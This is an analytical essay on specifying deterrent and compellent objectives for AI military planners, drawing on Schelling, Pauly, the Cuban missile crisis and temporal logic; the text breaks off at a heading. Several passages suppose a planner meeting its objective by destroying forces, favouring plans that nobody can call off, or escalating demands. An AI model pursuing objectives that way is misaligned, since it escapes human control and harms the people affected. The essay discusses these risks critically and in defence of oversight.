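# Why compellence is harder than deterrence to specify as an objective for an AI planner

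## Deterrence, compellence and what a planner's objective contains

In the study of international conflict, coercion means influencing an adversary's choice by threatening or inflicting harm that the adversary can avoid by giving way. It takes two forms. Deterrence uses a threat to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence uses a threat, or harm already under way, to make an adversary do something or stop something. The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he argued that it is usually harder to achieve than deterrence. Armed forces have since begun to use artificial intelligence to draft plans, and these systems work towards goals that somebody has written down. This raises the question of whether compellent goals are also harder to write in a form that a machine can plan by.

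### Coercion and brute force

Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force, which means taking or destroying what one wants without needing the adversary's consent. A bulldozer can clear a road whatever the other drivers want. Someone who noses an ordinary car into a busy junction is using coercion, because he threatens a collision that would hurt everybody and counts on the other drivers to value their cars and limbs enough to let him through. Schelling gives this example in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the book, and remarks that the threat will not work against an unmanned vehicle, since there is nobody inside to frighten.

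Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military readers, illustrates deterrence with a sign outside a house that advertises a security system. A passer-by who keeps walking is unaffected. An overdue library book illustrates compellence, since the fine grows until the book is returned. Following Schelling, Biddle explains that a deterrent punishment comes *if* the adversary acts, while a compellent one usually continues *until* the adversary acts. A threat meant to end a blockade or an occupation is compellence, because the adversary has to change what it is doing.

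Both deterrence and compellence need an assurance, which is a stated or implied promise that harm will not follow if the adversary complies. A fine gives a borrower no reason to return a library book if she expects to pay it either way. Let *c* be the adversary's loss from giving way, *h* the harm it expects if it refuses, and *a* the harm it expects even if it gives way. The adversary does better by giving way only when *c* + *a* < *h*. Threats raise *h*, while assurances lower *a*. In Schelling's extreme case, the victim is certain to die whatever he does, so *a* is as large as *h* and he has no choice to make.

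Force and threat can look the same from outside. Schelling's example is jail. If its purpose is to confine criminals so they can't commit crimes, success is the number of people confined. If its purpose is to frighten people out of crime, success is how few people the authorities have to confine. The cells and guards are the same in both cases, so a scorekeeper who assumed the wrong purpose would mistake success for failure and failure for success.

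Official usage has also been inconsistent. Biddle reports that a draft of the US Joint Chiefs' foundational doctrine, unpublished when she wrote, used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force, although a doctrine note of December 2019 used the terms correctly. An officer who had learned the term from the draft would read "compel the enemy to withdraw" as an order to drive the enemy out by force, and an AI system with the draft among its reference documents might do the same.

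### What a planner does with an objective

A planner is an AI system that receives an objective and proposes or chooses a sequence of actions to reach it. The objective is the written goal that a program or a person uses to score the planner's plans. In the simplest design, the planner generates many candidate plans, predicts the outcome of each, scores those outcomes against the objective, and returns the plan with the highest score. A language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text, usually gets its objective as a passage in its instructions and may never compute a score. If it doesn't, somebody has to judge the plan by hand or by simulation, and needs a standard for doing so.

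In either design, a plan's score does not depend on wishes that the author left out of the objective. Two plans that do equally well on what the author wrote get the same score, even if one of them would appal him. A good language model may well guess the unwritten wish, as a good staff officer would, but nobody can check the guess against an objective that does not mention it.

Armies faced this problem long before AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes the American use of body counts in Vietnam. Taking ground meant little in that war, so the number of enemy dead became the measure of progress. Units exaggerated the number to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would have revealed little about how determined the Viet Cong were to continue. Gallitelli cites Douglas Kinnard's *The War Managers*, which reports that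 only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. Software need not share the career motives behind the exaggeration, but an accurate count would still tell it little about the enemy's resolve. Counting the dead suits a campaign of brute force, whereas an American campaign to change Hanoi's mind needed some measure of Hanoi's willingness to keep fighting.

### Language models on military staffs

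Military staffs already use broadly similar AI systems, mostly to draft plans and run wargames. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning aid that combines large language models with simulations and interactive wargames (DefenseScoop, 2025). Within months US Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to try it in an exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). In November NATO ran a wargame that tested language models in all aspects of wargaming, which the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes as the centre's first AI-enabled experiment. Some US Army War College seminars have used the models to speed up adjudication, which means deciding what each player's move leads to (War Room, 2026). In March 2026 more than 150 people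 took part in the first game to use WarMatrix, which speeds up analysis and leaves planning and adjudication to human judgement, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026).

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports on a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, in which an AI system built courses of action in under a minute and 97 percent of its solutions were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. More important for coercion, "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan can meet that standard without anyone having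 asked whether the enemy would give way.

In all of this, the system advises a staff. Under delegation, it would make decisions itself and people would see the results. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) uses the term "agentic staff processing" for letting machines make staff decisions autonomously in pursuit of an objective, and argues against building staffs around it. Agent Network, a Pentagon programme launched in June 2026, is advisory by its official description. Its software agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* rules out autonomous selection or striking of targets.

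A bad objective can still influence a decision through advice. In a War College game in July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team take its first plan from Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The plan did not account for resource limits. The players noticed after half an hour, but one still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026. A better model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it might also make people more inclined to defer.

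Project Grant, which belongs to the Pentagon's AI office, is the nearest published candidate for a military planner with a coercive objective. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes the project as moving deterrence from static postures to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The office's head, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a congressional subcommittee that the project breaks down legal barriers between military and intelligence data. Neither description contains an objective, a method or a measure of success. "Dynamic pressure" sounds more like compellence than deterrence, but two words are weak evidence. Public accounts of these programmes mention no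 planner that works to a written coercive objective, so on the public evidence such a planner is still a design question, although a secret one may exist.

### Four parts of a coercive objective

Anyone who did design one would have to write down at least four things. Suppose, for example, that the library wants five overdue books back.

A planner's objective needs a success condition, the observable state of the world that counts as the objective being met. If a library wants a borrower to return five books, the condition can be that the five books are on the returns desk. It can't be that the borrower has learned respect for other readers, because nobody can see that. Counting the reminders posted would also be a mistake, because it measures what the library did instead of whether the books came back. The Atlantic Council's *Information fires* (2026) argues that Western armed forces often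 make the same mistake by measuring their actions instead of the effects, and that the inability to measure how well deterrence works leads to ill-defined responses.

The time limit depends on the kind of coercion. A compellent demand has a deadline by which the adversary must have complied. If the adversary could easily reverse its compliance, the demand also needs a hold period, which is how long compliance must last before it counts. A deterrent prohibition has no end date, but the planner's result has to be scored at some point. A deterrent objective therefore needs a review horizon, a date for scoring the result and renewing the objective while the prohibition stays in force.

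Another case is partial compliance, which means doing some, but not all, of what was demanded by the deadline. If three of the five books come back, the rule has to specify both what they are worth and what the library does next, because a score alone doesn't determine whether the library cancels the fine, reduces it, or lets it run on the other two.

The last part of the objective is the stopping rule, which specifies when pressure ends. Pressure may end in success, when the borrower returns the books, or in failure, such as when the fine has exceeded the price of the books and the borrower has clearly stopped caring. A person may also end it, for example if the librarian hears that the borrower is in hospital. Without a stopping rule, a plan that keeps fining the borrower forever can score as well as one that stops.

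### The valley

Suppose two states, Blue and Red, face each other across a valley, and Red has ten military units. In the deterrent version, the units are outside the valley, and Blue's objective is to *keep Red's ten units from entering the valley*. In the compellent version, they are already inside, and the objective is to *make Red's ten units leave the valley*. Both objectives are clear in English, but a planner given either one would still lack most of what it needs.

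| Part of the objective | Keep them from entering | Make them leave |
|---|---|---|
| Success condition | Does a lost patrol count as entry? A drone overhead? | How far must they go? May they leave engineers or supplies behind? |
| Time limit | On what date does Blue score the result? | By when must they be out, and for how long must they stay out? |
| Partial compliance | Is one unit inside for an hour a failure, or a tenth of a failure? | What are seven departures out of ten worth, and does Blue ease the pressure after them? |
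| Stopping rule | When may Blue drop the threat? What ends its response to an entry? | Does pressure end with the last departure, after the hold period, or when a person calls it off? |

The two columns contain nearly the same number of questions, though that number is a poor measure of difficulty. The deterrent column is easier in one respect, because Blue can answer some of its questions from the status quo. Red's units are already outside and only have to stay there. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that "Go back" leads to "How far?", and Blue has to invent the answer. But Schelling also doubted that anyone could define a commitment to a border in exact detail. He thought no state was likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wandered across the line.

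Deterrence has its own scoring problem, because a plan to do nothing gets full marks if Red never meant to enter. *Outline of Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes, lists this among the basic contrasts between deterrence and compellence. It is hard to know whether deterrence caused a success, and easier with compellence, where Blue can at least watch the units move after the demand.

A worse problem with both versions is that Blue could succeed by destroying all ten Red units, in the valley or in their barracks. A planner needs an observable success condition, and the obvious one in either case is *no Red units in the valley*. The verb "leave" implied that Red would still have its units and would choose to move them, but this condition requires neither. To stay within coercion, Blue has to add those requirements, for instance by specifying that the ten units still exist and are somewhere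 else on Red's own orders.

In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and their commanders announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. In Schelling's account, President Truman notified de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it had withdrawn from the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the message worked. Truman's demand had a success condition, French withdrawal, and a stopping rule, which was that the embargo would end once the French had withdrawn. Schelling mentions no deadline and no provision for a partial withdrawal. Truman could do without them because the shortage would get worse each day and he could decide how to treat a partial withdrawal if one happened. An AI planner running the same embargo would need both in writing, or a person to ask.

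## Schelling's argument that compelling is harder than deterring

In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling followed the Aosta story with his reasons for thinking that compelling is usually harder than deterring. He meant harder to achieve, and some of his reasons bear more than others on whether a compellent goal is also harder to write down. The reasons about dates, distances and promises bear on it most, because an author has to put those in writing, while nerve and credibility depend very little on how an objective is worded.

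### Who has to move first

A state that wants to deter can make its preparations and wait, but a state that wants to compel usually has to start something itself. If Blue deters Red by laying mines across the mouth of the valley, Red then decides whether anyone gets hurt. Schelling illustrates the difference with a soldier facing an enemy. To deter the enemy from advancing, the soldier can burn the bridge behind himself, leaving him no choice but to fight if the enemy comes. To make the enemy retreat, he would have to set fire to the grass behind himself with the wind blowing towards the enemy, forcing him to go forward.

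Schelling argues that in strategy the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to prevent a collision. The term comes from a doctrine in accident law that blames whichever party could still have prevented a collision when the other no longer could. A deterrer leaves that chance to its opponent by staying still, like a man who parks his car across a road. A driver who wants him to move has to get up so much speed that only the parked man can prevent the crash. But this may fail if a car takes longer to start than to stop, because the driver can still brake for as long as the parked man has time to get out of the way.

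A deterrent threat can also be far out of proportion to what it protects, because nobody has to carry it out if it works, but a compeller has less freedom. Schelling recalls the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is. The mate laughs, because a man with his throat cut can't tell them anything, and the captive knows it. Compellers therefore tend to begin with a smaller harm that they can keep up until it works. This means a successful compellent plan usually includes harm already done, while a successful deterrent plan may require only preparations. An objective that scores only the end state (*Red's units are out of the valley*) scores a week of pressure the same as a year of bombing if both achieve it.

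Schelling warns against drawing the contrast between waiting and moving too sharply. Red may not believe a deterrent threat until it has begun to advance and met resistance. Blue may then fight for the valley without much hope of holding it, to make each mile so painful that Red gives up. He calls this active or dynamic deterrence. Conversely, people often call it deterrence when one state tells another to stop an overflight or a blockade, although the timing is that of compellence.

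Schelling concedes that the difference between compelling and deterring may disappear once a war is under way. Armies do much the same things to take ground, hold it or recover it, and in Korea American troops were often on the tactical defensive in the North and on the offensive in the South. One difference may remain, because the side that held the territory first can state its demand by pointing to the old boundary. Having such a boundary may help someone write an objective more than calling it "deterrence" does, and a compellent demand can use one too. "Go back to where you were on 1 May" is easier to write than "stop helping the rebels", although both are compellent. Schelling similarly notes that a demand to stop reconnaissance flights, or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, obviously means stopping entirely. It is less obvious what a demand to stop supporting insurgents requires, because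 support is hard to define or even to observe.

### By when, and how far

Schelling argues that compellence needs a deadline, because "otherwise tomorrow never comes". Deterrence doesn't need one, since a deterrent such as a minefield works whenever someone walks into it. The deadline must give the adversary enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to comply yet. In his examples, it makes no sense to schedule an air strike on Cuba for next week if the Russians have another month to leave, or to plan a six-week bombing campaign that ends only once the Vietcong have kept quiet for half a year, because the punishment would come before anyone could know whether the adversary had obeyed.

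In these examples, the deadline has to fall after the earliest date by which Red could physically and administratively comply, and before the date on which Blue can no longer keep up the pressure. If Red's date comes after Blue's, no deadline will work and Blue has to demand something else. Schelling similarly argues that a coercer who moves from slow pressure to an intense crisis has to switch to demands that the adversary can meet quickly.

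Some demands can't be met quickly, such as staying out of a place or paying tribute for years. The coercer then needs a pledge, a hostage, or the ability to start the pressure again. Schelling cites the British air commander Lord Portal on the bombing of Arab tribesmen's villages. The British gave warnings first so that people could leave. The British terms included a fine and human hostages, partly so that the settlement could be enforced later without more bombing.

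The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* state that compellence, unlike deterrence, must have a deadline. *Arms and Influence* also contains evidence that this rule is too strong. Schelling reports no deadline for Truman's embargo, or for a landlord who turns off a tenant's water and electricity instead of throwing him out. In both cases, delay already harms the other side. The rule fits the threat of a single blow much better than it fits slow pressure. Even under slow pressure, a planner would need a date on which a person decides whether the attempt has failed.

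The preparations for a deterrent threat also often show how far the adversary can go before meeting resistance. It was clear what the American garrison in West Berlin would resist, but if it had pushed into East Berlin, nobody could have told where it meant to stop. Schelling imagines the West relieving Budapest during the Hungarian rising of 1956. "Budapest" would itself have needed a definition, and might have grown to mean the whole of Hungary. He recommends applying pressure at the point in dispute. Harassing aircraft in the Berlin air corridor shows that Berlin flights are the issue, while harassing the same airline over the Pacific leaves the airline wondering what else the Russians want. A planner that looked only for the most painful target per dollar would often choose the Pacific routes, unless its objective also required the pressure to be connected to the demand.

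Deterrent lines are vague too, and an adversary can exploit this with salami tactics, advancing by steps each too small to trigger the threatened response. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. States do the same when they send a patrol over a border and call it an accident if it meets resistance. If nobody objects, the patrol becomes a precedent.

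Suppose Red puts a survey team into the valley, then a fuel dump, then guards for the fuel dump. A planner scored on how many of Red's ten units have entered will report perfect success throughout. If the objective's author lowers the threshold to any person at all, a lost shepherd will count as an invasion. A review horizon can make this worse. If Blue treats Red's current positions as the status quo each time it renews the objective, Red can keep a small gain at each review, so the objective should refer to the original line. Schelling suggests building a reputation for occasionally reacting when one need not, like a booby trap placed at random. That may have been sound advice for a government that couldn't define its line, but a planner given this instruction would occasionally respond harshly to an honest mistake.

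### What happens after Red gives way

Deterrence gives the adversary time to check the coercer's assurance. Each day that Red stays out and Blue doesn't shoot, Blue has kept its word. A compeller has to say something like "move back a mile and I won't shoot, and I won't then ask for a second mile." Red can test that only by moving back. Schelling adds that starting a campaign gives the coercer the opportunity and the temptation to change its aims halfway through.

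Deterrence can have this problem too. If Red believes Blue is about to attack anyway, a bigger threat from Blue gives Red a reason to strike first. Schelling says people in the West forget about assurances because ordinary deterrent threats convey them implicitly.

*The Art of Coercion*, by the political scientist Pauly (2025), gives the fullest treatment of assurance. It describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. In the simplest case, a very strong state can certainly carry out its threat, but nothing prevents it from doing so after the target has complied. Pauly argues that even sincere coercers sometimes punish a target that has given way. Much of the earlier literature had assumed that promises of restraint are automatically believable, because punishment burdens the coercer,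 and a coercer that already has what it wants would gain nothing by it.

Compellence can fail when a coercer attaches the same punishment to several demands, because meeting one demand may not end the punishment. South African leaders in the 1970s and 1980s faced pressure over both their nuclear programme and apartheid. According to Pauly, they concluded that signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would bring no relief from sanctions, so they had little reason to sign. He finds the same problem in a footnote by Schelling, in which a threat of a father's anger lost its force when another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already."

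Coercers can also lose control of their own side. In 1757 a French general agreed to let the British garrison of Fort William Henry leave, but France's Native allies, whose only pay was to be plunder, attacked the column. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and ordered preparations to make the threat credible. The city surrendered, but his order to hold off reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives on Rotterdam. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, presents this as a failure of organisation rather than a change of mind.

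Finally, a concession can give the coercer new information. A state that admits to one secret laboratory may cause its adversary to wonder whether there are others and demand more. To address these problems, Pauly recommends that the coercer attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting a demand ends its punishment. The coercer should also restrain or buy off allies who could punish the target on their own, and show the target how much it already knows.

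Pauly's evidence comes from South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, where he uses documents and interviews to try to establish what leaders believed when they gave way or refused. He rates the credibility of threats and assurances himself, as low, medium or high, so a reader who doubted the theory might rate some episodes differently. One of his findings also counts against a strong version of the theory. The book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, reports that Iran partly cut back its nuclear programme in 2003 without any attempt to assure it. Pauly infers that a severe enough threat can lead a target to gamble on a weak assurance. An assurance that persuades a target may also fail later. Iran accepted limits in 2015, and the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Pauly told Brailovska (2026), in *The Limits of Nuclear Deterrence*, that the current war was making Iran look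 "a lot less like a success".

The simplest lesson for specifying an objective is that the plan should include releasing the pressure as an action. This matters especially for sanctions, because the coercer has to act to lift them, while it can keep a promise not to bomb by doing nothing. This step may be easy to forget. *When Do Threats Work?* counts on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, and a planner modeled on those documents would probably offer few assurances too.

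A planner that recalculates after every move could also add demands as Red complies, which is what worries Pauly. Once seven of Red's ten units have gone, Red is weaker, and the highest-scoring next plan may be to demand something more. A fixed written objective might help, since software can be held to the original demand more strictly than a politician can. But it would help Red only if Red knew the text and trusted Blue's officials not to edit it.

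### Giving way in public

An adversary that gives in to a deterrent threat can deny having done so. China could keep saying that it would take the island of Quemoy in its own time, and the Soviet Union could say that it had never meant to attack Western Europe. But Schelling points out that Moscow could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. An adversary that complies with a compellent demand therefore usually loses prestige or reputation by visibly giving way.

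The threat itself can make compliance humiliating. Schelling says the Americans might have left their base at Guantanamo without embarrassment if a drought had dried up its water supply, but after Castro turned off the water, leaving would have been a conspicuous surrender. Similarly, American bombing of North Vietnam may have given Hanoi a reason to reduce its support for the Vietcong while making that more humiliating.

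Schelling uses this to partly defend vagueness. Newspapers criticised President Johnson in 1965 for not stating exactly what the bombing was meant to achieve. But if every European journalist had known the demand, they would all have recognised compliance too. A planner, however, needs a success condition that somebody can observe. Blue could keep a precise condition private and say less in public, but it would then have to work out whether a quiet withdrawal was a response to the threat or an ordinary troop rotation.

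Schelling suspects that the United States was also unsure what it wanted. It may not have known which kinds of North Vietnamese help mattered most, or how far Hanoi controlled the Vietcong. A coercer this unsure may demand a result and let the adversary decide how to achieve it, as a father does when he demands better grades. But a government can try and fail, or succeed without trying, so an objective that specifies a result can lead the coercer to punish an adversary that did everything it could. Specifying actions avoids this, though Hanoi might have closed every training camp on a list without affecting the war.

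Compellence also depends on who holds power on the adversary's side. Schelling attributes Japan's surrender in 1945 as much to changes in who held authority as to changes of mind. In Germany, some generals could be coerced but Hitler could not, and the generals' plot against him failed. A planner that models "Red" as one decision-maker with one breaking point may put pressure on people who have no power to comply, or strengthen a faction that will never comply.

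### The costs added up

These costs can be added to the earlier inequality for when an adversary gives way. The longer version is an illustration with invented numbers, and neither Schelling nor Pauly states it. Let *v* be the value of what Red gives up, *f* its face cost, and *d* the cost of the further demands it expects to follow. Let *H* be the harm that Blue threatens, *p* the probability Red gives to suffering that harm if it refuses, and *q* the probability it gives to suffering it even after complying. Red complies when

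*v* + *f* + *d* + *qH* < *pH*.

Suppose *v* = 40 and *H* = 100. For plain deterrence, also suppose that Red loses no face by staying at home, expects no further demands, and trusts Blue not to attack.

| Case | *v* | *f* | *d* | *q* | Red complies if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Compellence, assurance believed | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Compellence, assurance partly doubted | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

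The same threat over the same valley has to be about twice as believable in the compellent cases. Rearranging the inequality gives *p* − *q* > (*v* + *f* + *d*)/*H*, so the threat's success depends on the gap between the two probabilities. A step that raises both by the same amount gains Blue nothing, which is the assurance dilemma. Doubling *H* to 200 would lower the three thresholds to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 if Red found the larger threat equally believable, but often it wouldn't.

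Most of the difference comes from the zeros in the deterrence row, which aren't always realistic. If Red's leader would lose 25 in face by cancelling an invasion he has already announced, and sees a 10 percent chance that Blue will attack regardless, deterrence requires *p* above 0.75. A private demand that makes Red lose only 5 in face and raises no fear of further demands requires *p* above just 0.45, so deterrence would be harder than compellence in this comparison. The inequality therefore supports a claim about typical cases, and experiments are needed to determine how much face leaders typically lose and how much they doubt assurances.

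It also connects achieving compellence with specifying it, because the wording of a demand can change *f* and *d*. If the demand is precise and public, Red knows where Blue will stop, which lowers *d*, but everyone can watch Red obey, which raises *f*. Vague wording raises *d* and lowers *f*. To know which is better, Blue needs some idea of whether Red's government fears humiliation more than the next demand.

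### The ideal compellent action

Schelling describes an ideal compellent action, which would meet the following conditions.

1. It does very little harm if the adversary complies, and great harm if the adversary does not.
2. It allows enough time for the adversary to comply.
3. Once it has begun, the coercer can neither recall it nor stop it.
4. It stops automatically when the adversary complies.
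5. The adversary understands all this.
6. Complying costs the adversary less than the threatened harm would, even counting prestige and self-respect.

Under these conditions only the adversary can prevent the harm, and it wouldn't matter which side feared it more. Schelling finds hardly any examples of this in international politics. An armed convoy driving towards a barrier on the Berlin Autobahn sometimes comes close, since its commander could turn round but the consequences would be intolerable.

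Schelling then describes weaker types of action. In the type closest to the ideal, either side can still stop the harm, the coercer by changing its mind or the adversary by complying, and the contest becomes a test of nerves. An action that the coercer can't recall but that doesn't stop automatically on compliance is weaker, because the adversary has to ask what else the coercer will want. The weakest type is an action that only the coercer can stop, and can stop at any time, whether or not the adversary has complied.

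The third condition conflicts with the normal requirement that a person can halt an AI system. Rewarding a planner for satisfying Schelling's list would favour plans that nobody can call off. Schelling recognised that a way to call off the threat is valuable if the coercer has misjudged the adversary or demanded the impossible, but weakens the threat if the adversary knows about it. Whoever writes the planner's objective therefore has to accept a somewhat weaker threat to keep human control.

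The fourth condition does less damage to human control, and some threats meet it without meeting the third. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes how President Erdoğan of Turkey threatened in 2016 to put refugees on buses to Europe unless the European Union helped pay for their care. Money spent on housing and feeding the refugees in Turkey would also have removed much of his means and motive for carrying out the threat. He could have called the buses back at any time.

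### Cuba, 1962

Schelling's main example begins with a failure of deterrence. On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy announced that there was no evidence of offensive weapons in Cuba, such as ground-to-ground missiles. If there were, he said, "the gravest issues would arise" (State Department, *Editorial Note*). He identified the forbidden weapons fairly well but did not say what the punishment would be. Schelling thinks some part of the American threat was unclear or not credible. The threat may also have come too late to be purely deterrent. Kennedy said in October that the size of the deployment showed months of planning. If so, he had been telling the Soviet Union to stop something it had already begun.

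An American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them on the 16th. The Soviets could now leave the missiles where they were, so Kennedy had to make the next move. His advisers first leaned towards air strikes, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, its official history of the crisis. By 20 October he was ready to choose a blockade, which he called a quarantine, while also preparing an air strike. He announced the quarantine on the evening of the 22nd.

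Schelling admires this choice because it let a compellent campaign partly wait for the other side to act, as deterrence does. With the navy in place, Soviet captains and their government had the last clear chance to avoid a clash. The Americans were physically able to let the ships pass, but could hardly do so after such a public commitment. He says Moscow had about forty-eight hours to instruct its ships. According to the documents, it had slightly less than forty, since Kennedy (1962) set the start of the quarantine at 2 p.m. Greenwich time on the 24th. By that afternoon Soviet ships had begun to turn back.

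The blockade could deter new deliveries, but it couldn't remove the missiles already in Cuba and put only indirect pressure on the Soviet Union to do so. On 27 October, Robert Kennedy privately made a more urgent threat. He told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that time was running out and that the United States would remove the missiles if the Soviet Union didn't. He also mentioned a pledge not to invade Cuba and said that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, though he denied that their removal was part of a deal. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the weapons from Cuba.

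The deadline, the assurance and the concession over Turkey thus arrived almost together, so it is difficult to say which of them worked. In 1966 Schelling could report only a widespread suspicion of a missile trade involving Turkey, because American officials refused to acknowledge it for twenty-five years. Their secrecy limited the American loss of face. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* argues that the pledge not to invade was decisive, which Pauly acknowledges is a minority view. It relies on research in Russian archives by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October, which contained the pledge but no missile trade. The finding is evidence that the trade was not the deciding factor, but it doesn't separate the effect of the pledge from that of the fear of an imminent attack.

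Schelling also says it was "perfectly clear" what the United States wanted, though he allows that there might be some dispute about things the Russians had left behind. That dispute was serious. Khrushchev had promised to remove the "arms which you described as offensive", and early in November Kennedy insisted that these included Soviet IL-28 bombers. Khrushchev called that a new demand. Kennedy could point to his quarantine proclamation, which listed bomber aircraft among the prohibited weapons, although it prohibited their delivery and did not mention removing those already in Cuba.

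On 8 November the Soviet negotiator reported that all 42 missiles had left Cuba and said he expected the Americans to fulfil their side of the bargain, but the Americans kept the quarantine. Robert Kennedy offered to end it at once if Moscow ordered its bombers out of Cuba and they were gone within thirty days. Khrushchev replied that thirty days was too short. According to the State Department, Washington was ready by 19 November to warn of a more drastic quarantine, and on the 20th Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers within a month. Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, treat these weeks as a continuing crisis.

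This must have looked to Moscow like the weaker type of compellent action, in which compliance doesn't automatically end the pressure. Schelling had imagined the Americans having afterthoughts about anti-aircraft batteries, but the actual dispute was about bombers. Washington thought the Soviet Union had complied only in part. Listing the weapons in the original demand would have settled which government was right, but it might have made the demand harder to accept in October.

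Khrushchev had accepted United Nations inspection as one of the terms, but he couldn't deliver it because Castro refused to allow it on Cuban soil. The Americans instead counted missiles on the decks of departing ships and kept flying over the island. In *The President's News Conference* of 20 November, Kennedy (1962) said that important parts of the understanding were still unfulfilled, and he made peace in the Caribbean conditional on verification and safeguards. The State Department notes that officials agreed the same day not to give Khrushchev a formal pledge against invasion because he hadn't insisted on one.

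Kennedy nevertheless lifted the quarantine that afternoon, with the bombers still in Cuba. According to Real Time 1960s' *jfk soviet bombers and missiles out of cuba*, he reported on 12 December that, in his government's best judgment, the missiles and planes had gone. A planner told to maintain the quarantine until all offensive weapons had left would have kept it going into December, even though Khrushchev had already agreed to remove them. If told to stop once Khrushchev promised to remove the weapons, it could have stopped on 28 October, before anyone had settled whether the promise covered the bombers.

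## Success conditions and time limits written as formal goals

Temporal logic can state exactly the difference between waiting for a promise and waiting for a departure, as in the Cuban example. It adds words about time, such as "always" and "eventually", to ordinary logic. Computer scientists first used it to check that programs behave correctly, and some now use it to write goals for planners and learning systems. In this notation, the deterrent and compellent goals for the valley have different logical types, but adding a deadline gives them the same type. They still differ in how much Blue has to know about Red before it can set the dates.

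### The valley in temporal logic

A formula in temporal logic is true or false of a record, which here lists the state of the valley on each day. Let *out* mean that no Red unit is in the valley that day. Blue first has to settle what counts as a unit and where the valley ends, and the logic is no help with that. It can then write several goals:

- *Always out*: Red is out on every day from now on.
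- *Eventually out*: Red is out on at least one day.
- *Eventually always out*: from some day onwards, Red is out every day.

The deterrent goal is *always out*. Blue will know it has failed on the first day that a Red unit enters, but can never confirm that it has succeeded, because Red could still enter tomorrow. The goal *eventually out* is met on the first day without Red, but Blue can never confirm that it has failed, because a force that has stayed for ten years might leave tomorrow. However, Blue wants Red to leave and stay away, which is *eventually always out*. No finite record can confirm or refute that goal, because Red might return if it has gone, and might yet leave for good if it is still there.

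A compellent goal needs both a deadline and a hold period before Blue can score it. Blue might require Red to be out by day *d* and to stay out for *h* days in a row, counting the first day out. Blue can then score the goal by the end of day *d* + *h* − 1 at the latest. A deterrent goal needs only a review horizon, which replaces *always out* with *out every day up to day n*.

The table scores three eight-day records by hand. I marks a day with Red in the valley and O a day with Red out.

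| Goal | O O O O O O O O | I I I O O O O O | I I I I O I I I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always out | Undecided | Failed on day 1 | Failed on day 1 |
| Out every day up to day 8 | Succeeded on day 8 | Failed on day 1 | Failed on day 1 |
| Eventually out | Succeeded on day 1 | Succeeded on day 4 | Succeeded on day 5 |
| Eventually always out | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Out by day 5, then for 3 days in a row | Succeeded on day 3 | Succeeded on day 6 | Failed on day 6 |

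In the right-hand record, Red is out of the valley on only one of the eight days, day 5, but that is enough for *eventually out* to count as a success. Adding a hold period makes it a failure, because Red's three days out would have had to begin by day 5, and Red is back on day 6. In the left-hand record, Red is never in the valley, yet two of the three compellent goals still succeed. A goal meant to reward compellence must therefore also require that Red was in the valley when Blue made the demand.

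The two records that begin with Red inside show a drawback of *always out*. Once Red has entered, the goal has failed for good, so a planner with only this objective would have no reason to get Red out or to keep a second unit from following the first. Blue then needs a new objective, which is compellent. A deterrent objective is therefore incomplete until it specifies what to do after an entry, even if that is only to call a person.

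### Safety and liveness

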